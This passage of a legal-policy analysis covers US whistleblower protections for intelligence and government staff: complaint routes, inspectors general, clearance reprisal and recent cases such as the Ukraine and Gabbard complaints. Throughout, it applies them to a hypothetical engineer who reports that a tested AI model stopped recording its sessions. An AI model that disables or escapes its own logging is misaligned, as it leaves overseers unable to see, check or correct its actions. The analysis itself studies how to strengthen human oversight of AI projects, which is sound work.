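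The Federal Circuit gave weight to Chambers's experience in public safety and to her supervisor's admission that patrol numbers could affect traffic safety. An engineer who tests models would benefit from her expertise in the same way, and an email in which a manager concedes that the missing log is worrying would be valuable evidence. Disagreement among experts should not defeat her claim, because the observer only has to be able to reach her conclusion reasonably.

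Under this standard, a whistleblower may be wrong about the facts, but the danger she believes in must still be substantial and specific, so a sincere fear that advanced AI will end badly is not enough.

Intelligence staff have wider protection in some respects. Just Security's *SSCI Could Shake Up the Intelligence Community's Whistleblowing System*, an analysis by two whistleblower specialists, notes that section 3234 protects reports of "mismanagement", whereas civil servants must show "gross" mismanagement. The managers would say that weighing a test result and making a decision is ordinary management, but the engineer would have a decent argument if the managers had skipped a review they normally carry out.

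If the NSA engineer in variant A complains to the inspector general of the intelligence community, a separate ban on reprisal in the U.S. Code protects her unless she knew the complaint was false or made it with willful disregard for the truth. An honest mistake is protected even if it was unreasonable. She can therefore report more kinds of problems than the civil servant in variant B, although she has far weaker means of enforcing her protection.

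### Proposals to widen the tests

Congress has already widened the definition of urgent concern once. The Senate intelligence committee tried to simplify it in 2021, but Congress did not adopt the new wording. The committee tried again the next year in S. 4503. The House's version of the bill contained nothing comparable, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022) notes, but the change became law in December 2022. A concern no longer has to involve classified information. If the worker takes it to the inspector general of the intelligence community, it also no longer has to fall under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence.

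The change does little for the engineer, whose information is classified anyway. DeVine reads it as letting employees use the route to report problems with any activity important to national security. But Congress kept the words "intelligence activity", so an Energy Department employee would be unwise to rely on that reading. Congress also kept the exclusion of policy differences.

Staff may not find the new definition where they expect it. Congress re-enacted the law on inspectors general four days after widening the definition, but used a text from October 2021. The U.S. Code therefore still shows the old definition in the provision for the NSA and the other defense intelligence agencies, with the amendment in a note underneath. DeVine treats the definitions as equivalent, but a worker who read the provision without a lawyer could easily be misled.

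S. 4503 also contained a more radical proposal, which would have let intelligence staff take complaints to Congress whether or not an inspector general considered them urgent. That would have made the arguments about training runs and policy differences much less important. Congress had not added the proposal to the statute by the end of 2024.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests changing the danger test by extending the law for contractors to anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Current law already includes reasonable belief, so the change is in what the worker has to believe. The engineer would no longer need to believe that harm was likely or close, only that telling an inspector general about the log made a catastrophe less likely, which is easy to defend.

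The proposed test may be too easy to meet, because almost any warning about a powerful model might slightly reduce the chance of disaster, and the proposal sets no minimum reduction. The test also would not protect a worker who reports a serious danger that falls short of catastrophe, so Congress would have to add it to the existing test rather than replace the existing one.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* makes a more cautious proposal. It would keep the words "substantial and specific", protect anyone who believes in good faith that the danger exists, and add national security to public health and safety. This would cover stolen weights and corrupted intelligence, but the engineer would still have trouble showing that an unprecedented harm was specific.

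Congress has used looser wording elsewhere. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that federal law protects railroad workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. Under a similar rule for AI, the engineer could report the missing log as a hazardous condition without having to predict an accident. Such a rule suits her case better than either of the other proposals.

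Another approach is to protect staff who report that a project has broken its own safety policy. If the project had promised to keep complete logs, the engineer could point to the broken promise and avoid the argument about probabilities. Bullock and Arnold warn against requiring such a violation for protection, because an organization could then reduce its exposure by promising less. Such a violation would be useful as an additional ground for protection, though a project worried about complaints might still write weaker rules.

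### Would a looser test protect policy disputes?

Some staff in a state AI project will think it is moving too fast, oppose military uses of AI, or wish the project did not exist. Under a loose test, any of them could gain protection by describing a decision they dislike as a danger. Managers might then hesitate to discipline a poor performer who had filed a complaint, and inspectors general with few AI specialists could spend months on arguments that belong in a policy meeting. These problems would be serious in a program whose leaders believe they are racing a foreign rival.

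But safety can rarely be separated from policy in the way the objection assumes. Chambers was both arguing about her budget and describing a danger on the road. The Federal Circuit considered her statements individually, protecting the one about accidents but not the one about how much money she had requested. An inspector general could do the same with a long complaint about an AI model.

A complainant's politics are a poor guide to whether the complaint is true. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the inspector general in the 2019 case found signs of possible political bias in the employee who complained but still judged the allegations credible.

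Protection also gives a worker less power than the objection implies. Managers can still reject a protected report and run the model, and they lose only the right to punish the person who made it.

A broad test for protected concerns carries less risk of public disclosure in classified programs, because cleared workers may give classified information only to authorized recipients. A mistaken complaint would take up investigators' time but would not make the model's secrets public. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could set a similar limit if companies fear for their trade secrets, by protecting only reports to a designated government office.

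The remaining problem is the number of complaints, which Congress could reduce by requiring each report to describe something concrete, such as a test result, a missing safeguard or an action the model took. The engineer could meet that requirement in a paragraph. It would exclude complaints based only on the belief that no government should build such a model.

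## How a classified complaint reaches Congress

According to DeVine, the authorized recipients of a classified complaint from intelligence staff include supervisors up to the agency head, the agency's inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, the inspector general of the intelligence community, and the congressional intelligence committees and their members. But the law does not protect a worker who ignores the procedures for handling classified information. The engineer in variant A therefore can't hand her test report to a senator just because he sits on an intelligence committee. Under the 1998 Act, she can reach him by going first to an inspector general.

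In December 2024, Congress amended the U.S. Code so that workers who follow the security procedures do not break their nondisclosure agreements by telling an inspector general classified information they had no authority to see. This could matter in a project that keeps its teams apart. If a colleague let slip that another team's model had also dropped its log, the engineer could put that in her complaint.

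Most people outside the intelligence agencies cannot use the 1998 Act. The engineer in variant B has to rely on section 2302 unless the president designates her office as an intelligence unit. That section protects her for giving Congress classified information if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The section provides no procedure for delivering the information securely.

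A contractor employee's access to the intelligence community's inspector general depends on who her company's customer is. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes a complaint that a defense contractor had used top secret material to make products and sold them to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence". The office turned the complainant away because their employer did not work for an intelligence agency, and referred the matter to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer whose company builds a logistics model for a customer outside the intelligence agencies would probably be turned away too.

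### Why the route runs through inspectors general

Before the 1998 Act, some intelligence employees took complaints straight to the committees. Managers discouraged this but, as far as the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence knew, did not punish it. That understanding began to break down in November 1996, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel asserted that Congress could not give junior officials a right to pass classified information to its members without permission. The Senate disagreed and in March 1998 voted 93 to 1 for a bill protecting such disclosures. The administration called the bill unconstitutional and threatened a veto.

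Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, looked for a compromise. He asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems, and they wanted a protected way to report through their own agencies' inspectors general. His bill at first acknowledged that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional cases. Administration witnesses thought the Constitution required this "holdback" power, while others considered it an unprecedented surrender by Congress. Goss removed the provision, expecting agency heads to settle the hardest cases by talking to the committees.

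However, the bill required workers to get security instructions from the agency head before contacting the committees directly. That requirement is still law, and it sets no deadline for giving the instructions. An agency head who has no statutory power to block a complaint can therefore delay it by not sending them.

### From complaint to committee

Suppose the NSA engineer submits a written complaint on March 1. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, she can take it to the inspector general of the intelligence community or to the Defense Department's inspector general. She can reach the Defense Department's inspector general directly or through the NSA's inspector general, who has seven days to forward the complaint. If she goes through the NSA, it should arrive by March 8.

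The engineer also has to confirm that she intends to report to Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. Before December 2024, that period started when the complaint arrived, but now it starts with this confirmation. A worker who thinks that filing is enough could therefore wait for a decision that the inspector general doesn't have to make. If the engineer confirms on March 8, the inspector general has until March 21 to decide.

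If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible or takes no action, the worker may go directly to the congressional committees after giving notice and receiving security instructions. The law is less clear about what happens if the inspector general decides that the complaint is not an urgent concern. DeVine reads the 1998 Act as letting workers inform the committees even then, but a flow chart published by the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community shows the process ending at that point. The office's reading prevails in practice because the Act bars courts from reviewing what inspectors general and agency heads do under this procedure.

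If the inspector general finds the complaint credible and sends it to the head of the NSA on March 21, the head has until March 28 to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments he wants to add. He decides for himself whether the complaint gives him a conflict of interest. If he decides it does, he returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and the secretary of defense instead. The provision for the inspector general of the intelligence community contains no conflict rule, so a complaint about the Director filed with that inspector general goes to the Director.

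The agency head might also refuse to forward a complaint that the inspector general found credible. The Act lets a worker contact the committees directly if the inspector general did not find her complaint credible or did not forward it accurately, but its text does not mention a refusal by the agency head. A worker with a convincing complaint could therefore have less right to contact the committees than a worker with a doubtful one. The House committee probably did not intend this, since its 1998 report described the right as applying whenever a complaint did not reach Congress.

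A whistleblower who has tried every other channel may still tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and when, but not what it contains. The member can then ask for the complaint.

The procedure does not stop the project from using the model in the meantime. If five sessions a day go unrecorded, as in the earlier example, the total will reach 140 by March 28, even if every official meets every deadline.

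### How often workers have used the Act

Intelligence staff hardly used the Act at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently* summarizes a 2009 official report that counted ten complaints in the ten years from January 1999. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department received four each, and those of the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence received one each. Three complaints were urgent and credible, and Congress was notified of all three. The inspectors general judged six others not credible, and the report's figures do not account for the tenth.

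Three of the ten complainants also alleged reprisal, but investigators found no evidence of it. No inspector general thought that a complaint had been made in bad faith. The total may be low because there were few serious problems to report, or because staff did not know about the Act or did not trust it, since it did not protect them from reprisal in those years.

Complaints are more common now. The inspector general of the intelligence community alone received seven between October 2025 and March 2026, but sent none to Congress. Three were not urgent concerns, two came from ineligible people, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

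In two of the three rejections, the office decided that the complaint was not urgent largely because the evidence was weak, with problems such as missing records and a lack of witnesses who could confirm the story. Weak evidence sounds like a reason to doubt a complaint's credibility rather than its urgency. The distinction matters because a worker whose complaint is "not credible" can still go to the committees, while under the office's flow chart a worker whose complaint is "not urgent" cannot. In one of the two cases, more evidence arrived after the 14 days were over. The engineer could easily have the same trouble, because she is complaining about a record that does not exist.

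### The 2019 complaint about the call with Ukraine

On August 26, 2019, Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, sent the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, the complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The Justice Department acknowledged that Atkinson had found it urgent and apparently credible. Maguire had seven days to forward it.

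Maguire did not do so. The White House Counsel's Office had told him that executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress, covered much of the complaint. His office also asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the complaint was an urgent concern. In an answer that DeVine dates to September 3, the lawyers concluded that it was not, and that Maguire therefore had no duty to send it to the committees.

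The employee had followed the rules and had the inspector general's support, but was stuck in the gap described above. The inspector general of the intelligence community must report to the committees when he cannot resolve a disagreement with the Director, and Atkinson used this separate duty to tell them a complaint existed. The committees could then demand it, and the dispute became public. The complaint reached Congress in late September and led to Trump's first impeachment.

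In March 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. If the same dispute arose today, the Office of Legal Counsel could not overrule the inspector general on that question. But the president could still claim executive privilege, and the agency head could still miss the deadline without facing a court. An inspector general's decision that a complaint is not an urgent concern is now final too, which gives a president more reason to care who holds the job.

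Atkinson's conduct is still disputed. In an April 2026 press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, ODNI accused him of having "aggressively advanced" the complainant's story. An inspector general who supports an embarrassing complaint about an AI project might expect similar treatment.

### The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee alleged in a complaint that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had restricted a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The complaint took more than eight months to reach anyone in Congress.

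Whistleblower Aid (2026), an organization whose lawyers represent the employee, set out the chronology in a letter to Gabbard's general counsel:

- **Mid-April 2025:** The employee files a one-page complaint.
- **May 21:** The employee completes it with classified evidence that investigators had requested.
- **June 4:** The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, finishes her review. She finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot determine whether they appear credible.
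- **June 6:** The employee gives notice of wanting to contact the committees directly. Johnson's office asks Gabbard's office for security instructions the same day, and asks again at least monthly after that.
- **June 9:** After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible. She still cannot assess the second.
- **November 21:** The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard to ask for the instructions.

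Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, became inspector general in October. According to his letter to Congress, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*, he raised the matter with Gabbard on December 4, she replied that her former acting general counsel had never told her about the request, and she approved the delivery on January 30, 2026. Fox wrote to the committees on February 2, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay, and congressional leaders saw the complaint that week.

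The two sides disagree about whether this was obstruction. Gabbard's press secretary denied any delay and said that the classified details had made the review "substantially more difficult" (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Fox accepted that there was a delay, but blamed the complexity of the material, the government shutdown that fall and the change of inspector general. Gabbard's general counsel argued that the law sets no time limit for security instructions, and that the employee had caused the difficulty by putting sensitive intelligence in the intake form. The employee's lawyers replied that the original page contained no such intelligence, and accused Gabbard of deliberately blocking their client.

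Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law required delivery within 21 days and that the delay looked like an attempt "to bury this whistleblower complaint", The Republic reported. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, agreed with the inspectors general that the complaint was not credible and called the coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard.

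Warner's 21 days are the inspector general's 14 plus the agency head's seven. The wording of the law gives him some support, because it requires the inspector general to send the agency head the complaint with a decision on its credibility, and does not clearly limit this to complaints found credible. But the inspector general's office forwards only credible complaints this way. Since Johnson could not decide whether this complaint was credible, the office treated it as one the employee would have to deliver to Congress, which required instructions from Gabbard.

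The first allegation looks weak on the public evidence. Johnson, a career official who had also served as acting inspector general under President Biden, rejected it, and Fox agreed that the employee had only speculated about the motive for restricting the report. But Johnson never managed to assess the second allegation, so Gabbard's office went further than she had when it described the whole complaint as not credible.

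A weak complaint does not excuse the delay, because Congress gave workers direct access to the committees for cases in which an inspector general does not believe them. Here the person accused controlled the last step. If Gabbard's account is right and she knew nothing until December, one lawyer delayed a complaint to Congress for six months by not passing on a message.

The employee may also not have been informed on time. The law requires an inspector general to tell a complainant about each action within three days, but the lawyers say they first learned of the June 9 decision from Fox's letter in February.

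The employee still had no security instructions after the complaint was delivered, according to a letter to Gabbard from Warner and Representative Jim Himes, which the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published on February 24. The complaint the leaders saw was heavily redacted. When they asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, a claim Warner and Himes called unprecedented for a report of this kind. Gabbard left office in June 2026. By November, Democrats were preparing to investigate the administration's handling of the spy agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*.

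### When only a few members may know

Under the 1998 Act, complaints go to the intelligence committees, but most of their members never saw the one about Gabbard. Officials showed it only to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the top Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. These members had to hand it back after reading it and could not take notes. Fox said the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, and that the agency that produced it would normally only describe it aloud to these eight people. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had been so sensitive that officials carried it to Congress by hand.

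A state AI project run as a special access program could easily receive the same treatment. The engineer's complaint might then go to eight of the busiest people in Congress, without the help of the committee staff who normally study technical documents for them.

The complaint could also go to the wrong committees. Under section 119 of title 10, the secretary of defense can limit reports on the most sensitive Defense Department special access programs to the chairs and senior minority members of the armed services and appropriations committees. If the engineer's project were such a program, the intelligence committee members who received the complaint might know nothing about the project, and the complaint might never reach the members who approved its budget.

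Inspectors general have better access on paper. An agency cannot withhold a document from the intelligence community's inspector general just because the document belongs to a restricted program. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

The office reported "substantive delays" in getting information during the six months to March 2026. It has no technical access of its own to most records outside the Director's office, so it often has to request them from the agency concerned. The people who supply the records sometimes work closely with the subjects of the investigation, or under them. To check the engineer's account, investigators might have to request the test records from the managers who approved the model.

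### Could the committees judge the engineer's claim?

Members of Congress could ask whether the log stopped, whether anyone found out why, and whether there is a second record that the model cannot reach. They would not have to decide whether the model is dangerous, and they would not need training in machine learning to notice if the project's managers had no answer. The committees also help decide how much money intelligence programs receive, so managers would have good reason to reply.

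Members of Congress would find it much harder to judge what a single test result indicates about the model's future behavior. The project's leaders could bring many specialists to explain why the incident was harmless. Under the rules used for the Gabbard complaint, members could not show the engineer's report to an outside expert, or even take notes to prepare questions.

It would therefore help if the engineer could brief them herself. They could ask her follow-up questions, and an inspector general who summarizes a technical fault may get it wrong. Whistleblower Aid made a similar argument in February 2026, saying that its client understood the complaint differently from how Fox had described it and should be able to explain the facts in person.

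The law lets the inspector general of the intelligence community hire expert consultants and commission studies, but it caps an individual consultant's daily rate at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, far below what leading AI researchers earn. The consultant would also need a clearance and permission to enter the program. It seems unlikely that all this could happen within 14 days.

An inspector general without such help might conclude, as Johnson did, that the complaint would be urgent if true but that its credibility was impossible to determine. The engineer would then depend on security instructions that have no deadline. The employee in the Gabbard case gave notice on June 6, and Fox wrote to Congress 241 days later. If the engineer gave notice on March 21 and waited as long, her complaint would reach Congress in mid-November. By then the project might have replaced the model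 with a more capable one.

This outcome is avoidable because an inspector general only has to decide whether the engineer's complaint *appears* credible, not whether she is right about the model. The House committee wrote in 1998 that it wanted inspectors general to have "only a limited ability" to judge credibility. It should arguably be enough that she is a qualified tester and that the test took place.

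An inspector general who rejects her complaint as not urgent can still investigate the missing log under ordinary powers. That might serve her better, since Congress would get a finished investigation instead of one engineer's word against her managers'. There is some precedent. The inspector general's office says its earlier work with Congress on how the Director's office was adopting AI led to several new AI provisions in the intelligence authorization law for 2026. But an inspector general can choose which problems to investigate and has no 14-day deadline for finishing.

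## Retaliation, security clearances and who can remedy them

Suppose the engineer's managers learn that she has complained to an inspector general, and a month later they take her off model testing and give her a poor performance review. Intelligence whistleblower law treats both as "personnel actions", along with firing, demotion, suspension, a pay cut, denial of training that leads to promotion, and any other significant change in duties or working conditions. Congress added threats to the list in 2022. These actions are reprisal only if her managers took them because of a protected disclosure, and that motive is usually hard to prove.

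### From the 1998 Act to the present bans

The 1998 Act did not forbid reprisal, even though, as DeVine notes, Congress acknowledged in the Act's findings that fear of reprisal kept staff quiet. A punished worker could do little more than report the reprisal as a second urgent concern.

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in 2012, protected the jobs and clearances of intelligence staff. A worker who had exhausted her agency's process could ask a panel of inspectors general to review her case. But a later president could have withdrawn the directive.

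The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2014 put both bans into title 50, as section 3234 for personnel actions and section 3341(j) for clearances. Congress added the panel in 2019. The directive listed an order to undergo psychiatric testing as a personnel action, but the 2014 act did not. A worker could still argue that such an order significantly changes her working conditions.

Unlike section 3234, section 3341(j) applies throughout the executive branch, so it matters in all three variants of the engineer's case. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a report keeps this protection even if the worker made it in the normal course of her duties or to a supervisor who took part in the activity she reported. The engineer's managers might otherwise raise both points against her, because testing models is her job and she told the people who approved the model.

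### Losing a clearance

A cleared worker who loses her clearance cannot do her job and will have trouble finding a similar one, because agencies must check a shared database for earlier revocations before they clear anyone. An AI engineer probably has better prospects than most, because commercial labs hire people without clearances. But she could no longer work on the classified model that worried her or reread her own test report.

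In a special access program, officials could take a whistleblower off the access list without revoking her clearance. Section 3341(j) plausibly forbids this too if the motive is reprisal, because its definition of an access decision includes whether a worker has a need to know. However, the officials could reply that her part of the work was finished.

Courts stay out of clearance decisions mainly because of the Supreme Court's *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine facility, partly because of his criminal record, and then fired him because his job required one. The Merit Systems Protection Board can normally examine whether an agency had good grounds to fire someone, but the Court held that the board could not examine the reasons for denying a clearance. It reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what a person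 might do, and that the officials responsible for the secrets are best placed to decide how much risk to accept.

The Board can still check the procedure. According to FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, this includes checking whether the worker received the reasons, saw the evidence, could respond, and got a written decision and an appeal. Courts have mostly applied the same reasoning to lawsuits over clearances. Critics think this goes too far because a judge can decide whether a manager retaliated without deciding whom the government should trust.

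Under *Egan*, Congress can still allow more review. In 1994 the House tried to add clearance decisions to the personnel actions in title 5, but the Senate did not agree.

This gap weakens even the laws that let workers go to court. In variant B, if the Energy Department first revoked the engineer's clearance and then fired her for not having one, the Board could not examine the reason for the revocation. In variant C, her company could tell a jury that she could no longer do the work because the government had revoked her clearance. An official who wanted to punish her would therefore run less legal risk by acting against her clearance than against her job.

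### What she would have to prove

Intelligence staff take a reprisal claim first to their own agency's inspector general, according to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* In variant B, the engineer might have to split her claim between two offices. A government notice, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, directs clearance complaints to the agency's inspector general, while civil servants take most other reprisal complaints to the Office of Special Counsel.

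In variant A, she might get an investigator from outside the NSA. Officials at the Defense Department inspector general's office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that their office investigates all clearance reprisal claims involving the department's staff (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2020).

The investigator first asks whether she made a protected disclosure. If he decides that the missing log shows neither mismanagement nor a substantial and specific danger, she will probably lose, even if her managers admit they punished her for reporting it. The uncertainty about which safety concerns the law protects thus affects her again, after she has already taken the risk of reporting.

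Next, she has to show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the action taken against her. This is fairly easy to show, because the disclosure need not be the only reason or the main one. If her managers knew about the disclosure and acted a month later, the timing would help her.

The agency can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing if the employee had not blown the whistle. The strength of proof required depends on what the agency did, according to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *External Review Panel Procedures* (2020). If it fired or demoted her, it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which roughly means that its explanation is highly probable. If it revoked her clearance, its explanation only has to be more likely than not. The investigator must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat to national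 security.

Suppose security officers find that the engineer took home a notebook with two classified words in it. If the agency fired her for this, it would need strong evidence that it would have fired someone who had never complained. Records of milder penalties for similar mistakes would weaken its case. If it revoked her clearance instead, it could argue that the notebook showed she might leak. Few people in a program with strict secrecy rules are likely to have a perfect record, so officials looking for an excuse may well find one.

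### How long a claim could take

The table follows a claim in variant A. It assumes that the NSA suspends the engineer's clearance for a year while it investigates her, then revokes it. It also assumes that she files a claim immediately but later takes the full time allowed to request an outside review.

| Stage | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension, with no right to appeal | NSA | 365 days |
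| Investigation of the reprisal claim | NSA's or Defense Department's inspector general | 180 days (the NSA office's goal) |
| Request for an outside review | The engineer | 60 days |
| Delivery of the case records | The inspector general who investigated | 30 days |
| Decision whether to convene a panel, and notice of it | Inspector general of the intelligence community | 104 days |
| Panel review | Three inspectors general | 270 days |
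| Response to the panel's recommendations | Head of the agency | 90 days |

This adds up to 1,099 days, about three years. It could be shorter if some stages finish early, or longer, because the 180 days are only a goal and the agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that this is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security.

The law allows government employees to keep their employment status during a clearance appeal, but only "to the extent practicable". A contractor's employee has no government job to keep, and her company may be unwilling to pay her for three years while she cannot do her work.

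### The panel and the agency head

The inspector general of the intelligence community decides whether to convene the panel and usually chairs it. Under the 2020 procedures, a computer program picks the other two members at random from the inspectors general of 11 departments and agencies. They cannot review a decision by their own agency. The panel gives the engineer new reviewers, but she cannot insist on one.

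The panel upholds the first decision unless it finds a serious error of fact or law, important new evidence, or a fundamental unfairness. It can uphold a factual finding if a reasonable person might accept the evidence for it, even if others would disagree. In a clearance case, the first investigator defers to the agency, and the panel then defers to the investigator.

New evidence counts only if the engineer could not have obtained it earlier. An email that supports her case should qualify if it was in a file she had no permission to read. But she would first have to learn that the email exists, and by then she would have lost access to the building.

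If she wins, the panel can recommend, but not order, that the agency return her, as nearly as practicable, to the position she would have held without the reprisal. In a clearance case, it can likewise only recommend that the agency *reconsider* her eligibility.

The U.S. Code requires the agency head to give the recommendation "full consideration" and report within 90 days what he has done. He can comply by reporting that he has done nothing. If he does not reply, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the president. The inspector general also reports the panel's recommendations and the agencies' responses to the intelligence committees every year, so Congress would learn of a refusal. But the engineer cannot force the agency head to act, and DeVine notes that the 2014 clearance provisions allow neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit.

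### How many claims succeed

The public data is poor. GAO's 2020 review covered the inspectors general of the CIA, the NSA, three other intelligence agencies and the intelligence community as a whole. Between October 2016 and September 2018, these offices received 5,794 complaints and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873. Closed cases took an average of 113 days at the fastest office and 410 at the slowest, and the remaining 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

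These totals cover complaints of every kind, including routine reports from security offices, so they cannot show how reprisal claims fare. GAO gives a somewhat narrower count in explaining how it chose its sample. Between October 2016 and March 2018, five of the offices closed 92 cases involving either alleged reprisal or misconduct by senior leaders. The sixth, which convenes the panels, closed none.

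The only available success rate for reprisal complaints comes from an unfinished inspection. The Daily Beast reported that inspectors for the intelligence community's inspector general had examined 190 cases of alleged reprisal in six agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in one of them, after 742 days. Wayne Stone, the office's acting head, stopped the inspection in April 2017, when it was nearly complete, after learning that one of the inspectors was himself a whistleblower with a pending case. That was a conflict of interest, but Stone could have given the files to someone else.

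The success rate of one in 190 does not show how many of the losing claims deserved to win. The agencies missed 18 cases of reprisal if 19 of the 190 workers had suffered it, but made no mistakes if only one had. Some of the cases were still open, and an agency may have quietly settled others. Weak claims are probably common, because a worker who expects to lose her job has a reason to file one.

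Still, it would be surprising if almost every claim were unfounded. Someone outside the agencies could check by re-examining a sample of closed files. GAO reviewed 28 files to see whether investigators had followed good procedure, but it did not assess whether their conclusions were right. It found evidence of supervisory review in all 28. All 39 investigators it interviewed said their offices' safeguards prevented bias, though they were judging their own work.

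GAO also found that three of the six offices did not always record whether they had told reprisal complainants about the progress or result of their investigations. This matters because workers have 60 days from receiving the final decision to request a panel.

Some workers eventually win. Andrew Bakaj, who later represented the 2019 Ukraine complainant, worked in the CIA inspector general's office and cooperated with an official from the intelligence community's inspector general. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the CIA office had opened an investigation of him in retaliation. According to NTD, he waited more than five years for that finding. Other CIA staff would have taken their reprisal claims to the same office that punished him.

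The delays extend beyond intelligence agencies. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found that about 85% of the Defense Department inspector general's investigations of reprisal and misconduct by senior officials ran past their time limits in fiscal 2018, although the office generally met its goals for quality. The engineer in variant C would depend on this office at first, though she could go to court if it took too long.

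Claims also leave out people who stay silent. In a 2010 report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Merit Systems Protection Board said that most federal employees who had disclosed wrongdoing or filed a grievance believed they had suffered for it. The finding is old, does not concern classified work, and records employees' beliefs rather than what investigators could prove. But such beliefs affect whether other employees report problems, such as an engineer who notices a missing log.

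### Are inspectors general independent enough?

This system depends on inspectors general being willing to tell powerful officials when they have broken the law. Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). One was Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that the number removed had reached nearly 20 by June 2026.

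Trump said he did not know the inspectors general he had removed, but that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs. He also called the removals "a very standard thing to do". Presidents Obama and Biden had each removed an inspector general, but not on this scale. A federal judge found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials who sued, because Trump could have given notice and removed them again a month later.

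The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) argues that several of Trump's removals were closely tied to critical reports or to inspectors general passing whistleblower disclosures to Congress. The clearest example may be Michael Atkinson, whom Trump removed in April 2020 after he had told Congress about the Ukraine complaint. It is harder to draw a conclusion about the 18, because removing so many people at once for such general reasons reveals little about why any one of them was removed.

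The inspectors general who remain have less support. The Congressional Research Service reports persistent vacancies, and political appointees in management jobs at some inspectors general's offices. It also reports an early analysis showing that some offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal 2026. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general. This closed the council for more than a month and took some offices' complaint websites offline.

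Acting inspectors general often fill the vacancies. Some observers think that acting officials who want the permanent job will avoid upsetting the people who can give it to them. Others point out that acting officials have the same legal powers as permanent ones and are usually career staff who value their independence.

The inspector general of the intelligence community is in an especially awkward position. The U.S. Code places the office under the "general supervision" of the Director of National Intelligence, though only the president can remove the inspector general. Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, took the job while she was Director. An engineer might hesitate to bring him a claim against officials who worked for her, though his background does not prove that he would favor an agency over a whistleblower.

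In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that people had "weaponized" the inspector general process. He promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints, as well as the long delays that can stall the careers of blameless officers. Lawmakers from both parties and good-government groups feared that his changes and the budget office's actions would discourage whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

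The 85% figure supports Hegseth's point about delay, and faster investigations would help whistleblowers too. Restricting anonymous and repeat complaints is riskier. If the engineer reported the missing log, got no answer, and reported it again after a second incident, she would count as a repeat complainant even though the second incident had strengthened her case.

The Integrity Committee, part of the coordinating council, investigates complaints against inspectors general. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released in June, found that it was doing this badly. Between October 2020 and March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints and completed 15 investigations. One official screened out frivolous complaints without the second review that the committee's standards required. The five investigations that GAO examined in detail took between 427 and 1,246 days, against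 a legal limit of 150. The committee's final reports also did not always match the investigators' conclusions.

These were complaints about senior watchdog officials, not reprisal claims against agencies, and many were probably irrelevant. But if an inspector general mishandled the engineer's claim, this committee is where she would complain about him. The council accepted GAO's recommendations. House Republicans said they might take the task away from it altogether, according to The Daily Signal's *Who’s Watching the Watchdogs?*

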